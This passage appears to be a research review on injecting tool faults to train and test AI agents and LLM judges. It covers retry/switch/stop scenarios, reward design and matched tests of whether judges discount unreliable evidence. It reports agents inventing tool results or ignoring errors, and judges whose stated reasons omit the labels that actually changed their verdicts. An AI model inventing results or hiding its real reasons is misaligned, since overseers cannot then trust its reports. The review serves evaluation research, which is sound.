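| Misleading signal | Content that diverts the reasoning | A page about a different Shannon |
| Redundant information | Too much irrelevant text | A birth date buried in a long page of notices |

They also tested 24 models, counting some twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. On customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.61 with tool faults and to 0.72 with unclear or inconsistent users.

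A developer must also choose where in a run to inject the fault. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) separates changes made before a call, such as edits to a tool's description, from changes to the result. A judge learning to discount tool results needs the second kind. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inject nine types of fault of this kind. For the six loud types, such as a timeout or a rate limit, the call does not run and the agent gets an error message. For the three silent types, the call runs normally and the software then empties important fields, substitutes an older value, or shifts a number by 10 to 25%.

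### Keeping the item solvable, or marking it unsolvable

If a fault removes the only evidence that could settle a question, rewarding the model for the original answer teaches it to guess. Wang and colleagues therefore allow only faults that leave the task solvable. Within that limit, they revise the instructions of a fault-writing model until its faults lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible. The resulting test is demanding, but its faults may be more severe than the ones tools usually produce.

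The same programming error can call for different responses in different tasks, so *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) labels each fault by the recovery it requires. A timeout, for example, may clear on the next call or last all day. In one run described in *AgentRobustBench* (2026), an agent looking up a bank balance treated an injected timeout as final and asked the user for the information again, when it should have repeated the call.

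*Bench2Robust* fixes the required response in advance by assigning every training task to one of three scenarios:

- **Retry:** the original tool still works, although individual calls may fail.
- **Switch:** one tool is blocked for the whole task, and another can do the same job.
- **Stop:** every route to a solution is blocked, so the agent should hand the task over to a person.

Without this control, an agent that blindly retries every call looks skilful whenever a fault happens to clear, and one that responds sensibly can fail through bad luck.

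### How many faults to inject

Agents are sensitive to even modest failure rates. When *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected 10% of tool calls at random in a test, scores fell noticeably at every level of difficulty. *Bench2Robust* injects a fault into 40% of calls to unblocked tools, so a run of five such calls has a 92% chance of at least one fault. It allows at most five of these faults per task and two in a row on the same tool. The paper describes this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates.

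Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tested the effect of widespread faults in training. Their method, NoisyAgent, has the model attempt each training task 64 times and perturbs at most half of the attempts, either by making the simulated user less clear or by corrupting tool results. Training begins without faults. Whenever the success rate on perturbed attempts comes within 5 percentage points of the rate on clean ones, NoisyAgent makes the faults harder and more common. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on food-delivery tasks when the researchers removed parts of the method.

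| Training | Test with faults | Test without faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No faults | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Faults in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Faults in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Faults in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Training with faults in every attempt produced worse results than training with none, even on the test with faults. On the clean test, it eliminated most of the improvement from training. Mixing attempts with and without faults mattered far more than gradually increasing the difficulty.

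Mixing clean and perturbed attempts raises the question of how GRPO should group them. Suppose a judge makes eight attempts at one item and is right in all four clean attempts but only one of the four perturbed ones. With a single group average, the five correct attempts each get an advantage of +0.77 and the three wrong ones −1.29, so most of the positive advantage goes to the clean attempts. NoisyAgent calculates advantages separately for clean and perturbed attempts. The clean ones then get 0, the successful perturbed one +1.73 and the failed ones −0.58, which concentrates the training on how the judge handled the fault. Dong and colleagues use a single group average. Neither team reports a direct comparison of the two methods.

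### Training on repaired runs

One way to use injected faults is to train the model to imitate examples of recovery. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) injected errors from seven classes into existing runs by tool-using agents. They cut each run off at the failure and had GPT-5 write the rest, including the steps that fixed the problem. This produced over 50,000 runs, and the training gives extra weight to the recovery steps.

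Most of the seven classes are mistakes by the agent, such as inventing a tool or an argument or misreporting what a tool returned. Faults in the tools themselves are covered mainly by a list of more than 55 failures that the trained agent consults while it works. The list gives a response to each failure, such as retrying up to three or four times after a server error or stopping at once if the access key is invalid.

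The table shows the share of failures from which four models recovered, and separates the effect of training from that of the list.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful runs | PALADIN without the list | PALADIN with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
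| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

For three of the models, training on repaired runs improved recovery much more than training on successful ones. Without the list, Llama recovered no more often after training on repaired runs than after training on successful ones. GPT-5 wrote the repairs, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly reflect how closely the models had learned to imitate GPT-5's repairs. Vuddanti and colleagues report that the models also recovered from errors missing from the list, but the rates they give for those errors are identical to the ones from the main test, which makes the claim hard to assess.

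Agent-Reflex derives its repairs by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. Dong and colleagues built 557 simulated environments and replaced some tool returns with failures from their log, sampling the eight families of failure evenly so that rare ones appeared often enough to learn from. Nine models attempted the tasks, and an analyser compared their runs and wrote 1,170 recovery rules. The researchers then returned Qwen3-8B to the point just before an error, gave it the relevant rule and kept the continuations that solved the task. They deleted the rule from the stored examples so that the model had to learn to recover without being told how. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, injecting faults into a minority of attempts.

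On *AgentNoiseBench*, the trained model averaged 29.1, compared with 12.3 before training and 25.9 for a model trained with NoisyAgent's method. Much of the gain came from greater general ability. On the customer-service tasks, tool faults lowered the trained model's score from 62.1 to 38.4 (62% of its clean score) and the untrained model's from 26.2 to 14.1 (54%). Removing the examples that began just before an error reduced performance more than removing either of the other two kinds of repaired run.

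### Reinforcement learning with temporary and lasting faults

*Bench2Robust* combines reinforcement learning with a written guide that the agent reads before each task. The guide lists how often earlier runs recovered from each error with each tool, which tool could replace it, and rules such as retrying once before switching. Training starts with tasks that need only a retry, then adds tasks that require a different tool, and finally adds unsolvable tasks until they make up a quarter of the mix.

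Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 20.1% of 402 held-out shopping tasks with injected faults. Training alone raised this to 26.4%, the guide alone to 36.9%, and both together to 40.8%. Its score on fault-free tasks hardly changed.

| Injected fault | Untrained | Untrained, with guide | Trained, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
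| Missing fields | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Outdated value | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Wrong value | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The guide more than doubled success after timeouts but lowered it when the tool returned a wrong value, perhaps because advice about retrying and switching doesn't help an agent that sees no error. Training raised success in the wrong-value case by 10.5 points. This is encouraging for judges, since wrong values are what they most need to discount, but the result comes from a single training run.

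Agents receive a reward for completing the task and a smaller one for partial progress. They receive nothing extra for stopping correctly on an unsolvable task, because the developers feared that agents would learn to give up early. Handovers rose from 23.7% to 33.3% of training runs once unsolvable tasks appeared, but the developers do not count this as evidence that the agent had learned when to stop.

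### Rewarding the use of good evidence

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of training helps a model when its context contains irrelevant material. Their test, NoisyBench, takes questions from 11 existing datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each of its 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage that resembles the question but does not help answer it. A language model checked that the passages neither changed the correct answer nor gave it away.

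Hard negatives lowered most models' scores the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Giving models tools such as a retriever and a calculator improved their scores on clean questions, but with any of the three distractions they did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues think agents trust whatever enters their context and carry early mistakes into later steps. A tool-augmented judge works in much the same way.

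Training uses a separate, purpose-built dataset called NoisyInstruct. Each example has a question and an answer, and may also have a distractor, a hint, or both. A hint is a short, encyclopaedia-style text that gives useful background but not the answer. Some examples have no distractor, so the model also practises on clean questions.

They compared supervised fine-tuning with two versions of GRPO. The first rewards only a correct and properly formatted answer. The second adds what they call a rationale-aware reward. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information between two markers, and a judge model awards a point if that text matches the true reference. This added reward gives no credit for identifying which passage is noise.

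The table gives average scores with hard negatives. These are harmonic means, so one very low score pulls the average down sharply, which explains the 6.3.

| Model | Untrained | Prompting | Fine-tuning | GRPO, answer reward | GRPO, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

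Fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of distraction. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which learning to imitate new examples damages skills the model already had. But fine-tuning worked in PALADIN and Agent-Reflex. PALADIN trained only a small set of added parameters, and most of Agent-Reflex's examples came from the model it was training, which may have limited the forgetting.

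Rewarding answers alone raised the average in eight of nine cases, although according to the paper's summary it fails to make models robust. For the two smaller models, it produced most of the gain with hard negatives. The rationale-aware reward then improved on that result in all nine cases, sometimes by only a fraction of a point. Unlike the answer reward, it distinguishes a model that used the right evidence from one that ignored the evidence and happened to remember the answer. The share of reasoning that followed a distractor also fell during training.

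NoisyBench's distractors are unhelpful, but they don't give false answers to the question. A model could learn to skip irrelevant passages and still believe a count of 342 words for a 362-word poem, because that count is directly relevant, though wrong.

### A recipe for a judge

The following recipe for training a judge is extrapolated from these agent studies, and nobody appears to have tested it. The developer starts with one labelled preference pair, in which a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words. Poem A has 362 words and poem B has 340, and they are otherwise equally good, so A is labelled as the better poem. The developer then makes five versions of this example that differ only in what the code tool returns.

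| Version | Tool results | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A has 362 words, B has 340 | Prefer A, using the counts |
| Recoverable crash | The first call times out, later calls work | Retry, then prefer A |
| Permanent crash | Every call times out | Retry, then abstain |
| False result that flips the verdict | The first program returns the counts swapped: A 340, B 362 | Count by another method, set the first result aside, prefer A |
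| False result that does not flip it | The first program returns A 355, B 330 | Count by another method, set the first result aside, prefer A |

In the last two versions, a different counting program must return the true numbers, or the judge could not discover the error. Rerunning the first program should return the same false numbers, as it would with a real bug.

The judge gives its verdict and marks each tool result as "used" or "set aside". The reward is:

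R = V + 0.5 × E

V is 1 for the correct output, −1 for a wrong verdict, and 0 for abstaining when the judge could have used the tools to find the answer. In the permanent-crash version, choosing either poem earns −1 because the judge would only be guessing. E is 1 if V is 1 and the judge has marked every result correctly, and 0 otherwise. E borrows the idea of the rationale-aware reward, but the software can check the marks against its own record of injected faults, so no other model has to grade them.

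The correct output therefore earns 1.5 in every version. A crash costs nothing if the judge recovers, unlike under TIR-Judge's reward. The judge also earns something for abstaining only where the developer has removed the evidence, which should discourage it from abstaining everywhere. The rewards for typical mistakes are:

| Version | Mistake | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rejects the true counts and prefers B | −1 |
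| Recoverable crash | Abstains after one timeout | 0 |
| Permanent crash | Prefers A without a count | −1 |
| False, flips the verdict | Believes the swapped counts and prefers B | −1 |
| False, does not flip it | Believes the false counts and prefers A | 1 |

The last row shows why the fifth version is useful. The judge reaches the right verdict from a false result, and a reward based only on verdicts would count that as a complete success. Suppose the judge makes eight attempts at this version. In two it checks the counts and earns 1.5, and in the other six it believes them and earns 1. GRPO gives the two careful attempts an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the advantages would be the same if the six had earned −1. So even a small bonus for correct marks can have a strong effect when all the verdicts are right.

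Before using the permanent-crash version, the developer should run the judge on the pair several times without tools. If it nearly always picks the right answer, it doesn't need the tools to decide, so the correct output is a verdict. This will happen often with well-known facts but rarely with word counts that differ by 22.

All five versions share one label, so the judge could also learn from the clean version that A wins and then ignore the tool. To prevent this, the developer can make a second set in which poem A loses a stanza and poem B gains one, so that only B exceeds 350 words.

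The same scheme works for search. If the two answers give Shannon's birth year as 1916 and 1918, the software can flip the verdict by changing the year on one retrieved page, leaving other independent pages intact. To create the version that does not flip the verdict, the software can change his place of birth instead.

Training should also include failures that the answer itself causes, such as a timeout when a submitted program never stops. If every failure in training were injected, the judge would learn that timeouts are always caused by the tool.

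### What can go wrong

The judge may learn to recognise the injection instead of the fault. If every artificial timeout reads "request timed out after 30s", the judge can memorise that sentence and miss a timeout with different wording. In *Bench2Robust*, repeating a call after a silent fault can return a newly corrupted value, so an agent could learn that false results change from call to call. A faulty word counter, however, makes the same mistake each time. CSEG-RM's added documents were also recognisable at first. A developer can check for such clues by training a small classifier to separate injected results from genuine ones, then rewrite the injected results until the classifier fails. Drawing on logged failures, as Agent-Reflex does, should help with error messages.

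Too many faults could make the judge distrust everything, and too few would give it little reason to check anything. If the five versions are equally common, two of every three results that look normal on the first call are false. Suppose the judge then notices a slight oddity that is three times as likely in a false result as in a true one. In training, the chance that the result is false is 86%. In use, if only 5% of normal-looking results are false, the same oddity should raise the chance to just 14%, so a judge that had learned the training rate would reject much good evidence. With 60 clean items for every 10 of each other version, a quarter of normal-looking results are false, which is still high but much closer to 5%. No study has established the right fault rate for training a judge, and NoisyAgent's results come from agents and measure completed tasks, not trust.

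Training can also improve how a judge handles loud failures without improving how it handles silent ones. Error messages are easier to collect and inject than silent faults, and recovery from them is easier to score. In *Bench2Robust*, 26% of calls get a loud fault and 14% a silent one. Better retrying can therefore raise the average score across all faults substantially, even while the judge still accepts false counts. Developers should report results separately for each type of fault.

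Training should also exclude some fault types entirely, including at least one silent type, so that they can be used for testing. A judge trained on swapped and altered word counts could be tested on outdated web pages. If it handles only the fault types it was trained on, it has learned to recognise specific problems and will probably believe a bad result caused by an unfamiliar one.

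## Testing whether a judge discounts bad evidence

A test of discounting has to check that a judge's trust falls for unreliable results and stays high for reliable ones, because a judge could handle unfamiliar faults well by distrusting every tool. Such a judge would reject the false count of 342 words for the 362-word poem, but it would also reject a correct count. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this in the experiments on copied news, where a note that all the reports had one source made it reject true claims along with false ones.

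The kind of judge being tested also matters. An untrained judge is a general-purpose model given an ordinary request for a verdict. A prompted judge is the same model with extra instructions or warnings about its evidence. A judge trained to discount has practised on unreliable evidence and received feedback. Nearly all published tests examine untrained or prompted judges.

### Matched items and clean controls

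The test compares two items that differ only in reliability. Suppose the judge's program counts 342 words in the poem and also counts the words in the test sentence "The gate—and then", which has four. The program gives 4 for the test sentence in one item and 3 in the other. A judge that discounts bad evidence should rely on the 342 much less when the program gives 3. If it treats the two items alike, it either believes or doubts tools in general.

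For a search tool, the developer can keep the page the same and change the site's track record. If the page contradicts an answer about Claude Shannon's birth date, the judge's confidence in that answer should fall much more when the site gets 90% of such dates right than when it gets 60% right. Invented people work better than Shannon because the judge cannot have learned their birth dates in training.

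The test also needs clean controls, in which a working tool returns a correct result. Kraishan's agents treated 26.8% of good results as problems, so a detection rate means little without this comparison. Some controls should include a harmless warning, such as a notice about outdated software before a correct count, to identify judges that react to any warning.

When the judge discounts a result, it should choose a reason from a short list, such as "failed its test" or "incomplete output". Otherwise, a judge that ignores the count and passes the poem because it rhymes gets credit for spotting the fault.

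Finally, the developer should compare the judge with a lookup, a few lines of code that reject any count whose test sentence came out wrong. If the judge catches only the faults the lookup catches, the developer could use the lookup instead. The test should therefore include faults the lookup misses, such as a correct count of a shortened copy of the poem.

### Measures and a worked example

Suppose three judges each assess 100 poems three times, once with no tool, once with a true count from a tool and once with a false one. Every true count points to the right verdict and every false count to the wrong one. A judge that ignores a count gives the same verdict as it would without a tool, which is right for 60 of the poems.

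| Measure | Believes every result | Doubts every result | Discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no tool | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False results set aside | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms: true results set aside | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Verdict flips: right with no tool, wrong with a false result | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Accuracy with true results | 100% | 60% | 98% |
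| Accuracy with false results | 0% | 60% | 54% |

The judge that doubts everything scores best at catching false results and avoiding flips. Only its false alarms and its accuracy with true results show that it also doubts good evidence. Overall accuracy can make the believing and discounting judges look similar. If 5% of results are false, the believing judge is right 95.0% of the time and the discounting judge 95.8%. Developers should therefore report the measures separately.

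### What judges lose without a source, or with the wrong one

The version with no tool shows how much a judge depends on its evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three untrained judges check 1,100 claims with and without the source document. The score averages the share of bad claims a judge flagged and the share of good claims it did not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8 without the document did worse than the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash with it.

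In another experiment, the judge looked for errors that people had marked in longer answers. Sometimes it received a source for a different question.

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| A source for another question | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

With the wrong source, the judge found more errors but also raised more false alarms. This suggests that it was simply flagging more problems overall, and that some of them happened to be real errors.

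The scoring rule can also create or remove an effect. In a larger comparison, the true source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% when a small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. When a complaint only had to quote the faulty text, the share fell from 95% to 92%. A fixed list of reasons makes the scoring depend less on such choices.

Kumar and colleagues also let a model revise its answers using the judge's complaints. The model had to follow detailed instructions that the judge could not see. After these revisions, the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no complaints, the share rose to 87%. If a tool failure leaves a judge without the material it needs, abstaining may therefore be better for the policy than guessing.

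### Untrained judges with an incomplete record

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) built a matched test around the error of citing a document that a newer one has replaced. They used internet standards called RFCs, whose publisher keeps an index of which RFC replaced which. Each item pairs a question about which document specified some technology on a given date with an answer that cites one RFC. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones.

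| Item | What the answer cites | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An RFC after its replacement | Whether the judge catches the error |
| Control | The newer RFC | Whether the judge objects to everything |
| Date control | The older RFC, on a date before its replacement | Whether the judge compares dates |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updates but does not replace | Whether the judge flags any document with a newer neighbour |

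The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer RFCs, but not the sentences saying that the newer RFC replaced the older one. In most conditions they also saw a line from a record of replacements. This line resembles a tool result, although the judges did not call a tool. A fault counted as caught only if the judge said that the cited RFC had been replaced.

With a correct record, Gemma 4 26B caught 47 of the 48 faults, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all of them. A lookup would do as well, so we learn little about the judges from these scores. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught. For the last two columns, the prompt also included a statement about the record's reliability.

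| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", marked as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every untrained judge did worse with the record than without it. Gemini had enough information to catch 23 of the faults, but it caught only one when the record listed the documents as in force. Looking up the documents in the damaged record would catch none. Even with the literally true wording "no replacement recorded", the judges missed many faults they had caught from the texts alone.

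Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Gemma passed every fault they missed without comment, and Claude did so for 13 of its 15. The result held when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the links, although 12 of the 24 faults were the same as before. With the new deletions, catches fell from 22 to 4 for Gemini, from 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, from 19 to 12 for Claude and from 17 to 0 for Gemma.

The judges' trust in the record is partly defensible, because nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. But a record that lacks half of all replacements would list none for 50% of replaced documents and 100% of current ones, so finding none should only halve the odds that a document has been replaced. A judge that was 90% sure of a replacement from the texts should still be 82% sure. The judges didn't know how many links were missing, so 82% is not a fair target for them, but it shows how far Gemini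 was from treating the record as one piece of evidence among several.

In a later run, Shah and colleagues allowed the judges to report that the record conflicted with the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini could therefore often identify a conflict that it had not reported earlier. This option is easy to add to a judge's output format, but it does not help the judge decide whether to believe the record or the texts.

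### What the matched controls revealed

The date controls showed that one judge objected to sound answers about as often as faulty ones. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults from the texts, about as many as the stronger models in the main test. But it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that cited the same documents while they were still in force. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to 5, so prompting helped this judge compare dates.

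Scoring complaints by their reason mattered most for correct answers. When given only the texts, Claude, Gemini and Gemma complained about roughly two in five of the answers that cited the newer RFC, but they never said that the document had been replaced. Counting every complaint would have made the judges look much worse at this task than they were.

The judges may have relied partly on resemblance between documents. Every decoy they flagged from the texts had almost the same title as its newer neighbour. New RFCs often repeat the title and abstract of those they replace, so resemblance is a reasonable clue here, but it might fail for contracts or laws.

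These tests are also small. With 24 matched pairs, at least six verdicts must change, all in the same direction, for a result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Claude lost 1 of 11 catches in the pilot, where different links were missing, and 8 of 17 in the main test. The results are better suited to comparing each judge with itself than to ranking the judges.

### Prompted judges and warnings about the record

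Calling the record an unverified note, or warning that it was incomplete, brought three of the four judges most of the way back to their text-only results. The gains were statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5, partly because Claude had fewer lost catches to recover. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

False alarms returned as well. The next table counts the decoys, out of 48, that each judge wrongly called replaced.

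| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Discounting the record after a warning will produce some extra false alarms. The judge sees the same words, "in force", for a decoy and for a missing link, so a warning should weaken its trust in both. Shah and colleagues argue that a judge weighing the record against the texts would have no reason to flag more decoys after the warning, because the record was right about every decoy. That argument goes too far, because the judge cannot tell from those words which entries are right.

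Their broader conclusion still looks right for Gemini and GPT-5.5. If these judges had given the record less weight, their false alarms should have landed between the levels with the trusted record and with no record. After the warning, their false alarms exactly matched the level with no record, so the warning seems to have switched the judges from following the record to ignoring it. A developer who adds such a warning should measure false alarms as well as catches and make sure the warning is true.

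### Recognising the better source without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated knowing which source is more reliable from acting on that knowledge. They tested 13 general-purpose models on invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed, for example about an object's location. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Developers use this kind of model as judges, but the study did not test the models on scoring answers.

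Each scenario came in two versions with the track records swapped. In one request, the model had to say which source had the better record. In a separate request, it had to choose between the two claims, A and B. The measure of influence is:

swap effect = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has it

An effect of 0 means swapping the records made no overall difference, and 100 means every choice followed the better record. The table gives results for the 300 most closely matched scenarios.

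| Model | Identified the better source | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |

These eight models almost always recognised the better source, but how much they changed their choices ranged from not at all to complete reversal. Schuster and colleagues had earlier found a smaller mismatch between the sources models call credible and the ones they follow.

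Zhang and colleagues do not call any of these choices correct, because the scenarios do not establish which claim is true. If the two claims are otherwise equally likely, Bayes' rule suggests that a model forced to choose should always follow the more reliable source. A source that is right seven times in eight provides a likelihood ratio of 7, and one that is right half the time provides a ratio of 1, so the better source's claim has a probability of 0.875. GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal fits this reasoning. But a forced choice looks the same whether a model is 51% or 99% sure, so a developer testing a judge should also ask for its confidence.

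A judge that responds strongly to how reliable its sources are may still respond weakly to whether they are independent. When reports came from separate evidence instead of one shared record, GPT-5.4's choices moved by 70.2 points. GPT-6 Sol's moved by only 0.7 points, but by 42.3 in another arrangement of the reports. The order of the reports in the prompt shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, so a fair test has to present each conflict in both orders.

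### Adding a weighting principle to the prompt

Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompts given to three Qwen models across all 500 scenarios. They first restated the relevant facts about the sources in prose, then arranged those facts in a structured record. Finally, they added a general principle for weighting evidence, which did not favour either answer. The table shows the swap effect at each stage.

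| Model | Original prompt | Facts restated | Structured record | Record and weighting principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

The principle added 39.2 and 47.2 points. Repeating the facts helped on its own, while the tidier layout made no significant difference to how the models used track records. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed almost no swap effect (at most 0.6 points under any prompt), but the principle did make it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins.

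As a control, some scenarios in the experiment ended with a trusted record that settled the question. All three models still answered every one of these correctly when their instructions included the weighting principle, so the principle had not made them doubt decisive evidence. This is better evidence of selective weighting than the warnings about incomplete records provide, but it comes from prompted models in short fictional scenarios. A developer could put a similar principle in a judge's instructions and show each source's track record next to its page.

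### Wrong references and irrelevant scores

Untrained judges don't always follow the evidence they receive. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade. The judges had to grade by the reference, even when the researchers had replaced it with a false one. Some replacements were plausible, such as one famous goalkeeper for another, while others were random, such as the name of someone who wasn't a footballer.

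The table shows how far accuracy fell on a science test, where following the false reference counts as correct. A large drop therefore means the judge often overruled the reference.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 points | 13.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 points | 22.0 points |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 points | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

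The judges resisted most when the false reference contradicted facts they knew well, and much less when it concerned facts that change quickly. When the replacement matched what a judge already believed, the drop nearly disappeared. Older judges can thus reject absurd evidence from memory, but a search tool is more likely to return plausible mistakes. GPT-5's small drop doesn't prove that it would believe a false web page, because it was instructed to grade by the reference.

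On the science test with random replacements, a stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. Lee and colleagues propose training judges to put the reference above their own knowledge. That would suit a benchmark with a trusted answer key, but if used alone for a judge with unreliable tools, it would teach the judge to accept bad tool results even when it knows better.

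Judges can also trust a reference too much when it is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that annotators considered correct but the original reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780. The sample is small, but as with the incomplete record in Shah and colleagues' test, the judges treated missing information as evidence against the answer.

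Another test gave judges information that deserved no weight. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Sometimes the prompt said the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier score. The drop was 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Those prompts also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect.

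A similar effect appeared when GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages that people had already labeled. When it saw a wrong label from an earlier check, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without it.

Warnings gave mixed results here too. In a test with one text, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores did not shrink the drop, which was 0.46 with the warning and 0.43 without it. In the labelling task, the wrong labels lowered accuracy by 7.8 points under the ordinary prompt but by 0.0 points with the warning. Shah and colleagues note that their warning named a specific defect in the record and that the judge had the contradicting texts in view. Either difference might explain why that warning worked better than a general instruction to ignore information. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant information from the prompt where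 possible.

### Stated reasons can miss what changed a verdict

A judge's explanation may leave out evidence that influenced its verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six older AI judges by attaching invented labels to pairs of answers. For example, they labeled one answer as dating from 2025 and the other as dating from 1950. They then swapped the labels and measured the change in how often the judge picked the first answer. They also counted how often its explanation mentioned the label.

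On factual questions, the date labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points and Llama3-70B's by 37, and neither model's explanations mentioned the dates. The labels shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 32 points, and 57% of its explanations mentioned the dates. On creative writing, the labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates.

A judge's explanation can also cite something that had little effect on its choice. Qwen3-235B mentioned labels about the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual questions, but swapping those labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

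Scoring a judge's reasons can show that it identified a fault, but the matched pair is needed to show whether the fault changed the verdict. For example, a judge might write that the word counter failed its test but still fail the poem because of its count. The developer should record that as recognition without discounting. If the judge sets the count aside without giving a reason, the change in verdict is still evidence of discounting, provided it doesn't also appear in the clean controls.

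### Trained reward models and tool errors

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests reward models by having them compare two records of an agent's work. One part contains 361 pairs with tool errors, empty results or partial failures. The better record usually shows the agent diagnosing the problem and changing its approach, while the worse one might show it repeating a failed call, ignoring the error or inventing a result.

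Choosing at random would be right half the time. The best reward model on this part, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, was right 75.4% of the time. The best general-purpose judge, Qwen3-30B, reached 74.9%, and GPT-5 reached 69.4%. A larger reward model based on Gemma-2-27B scored only 49.3%. Judges tended to reward any retry, even an exact repeat of the failed call.

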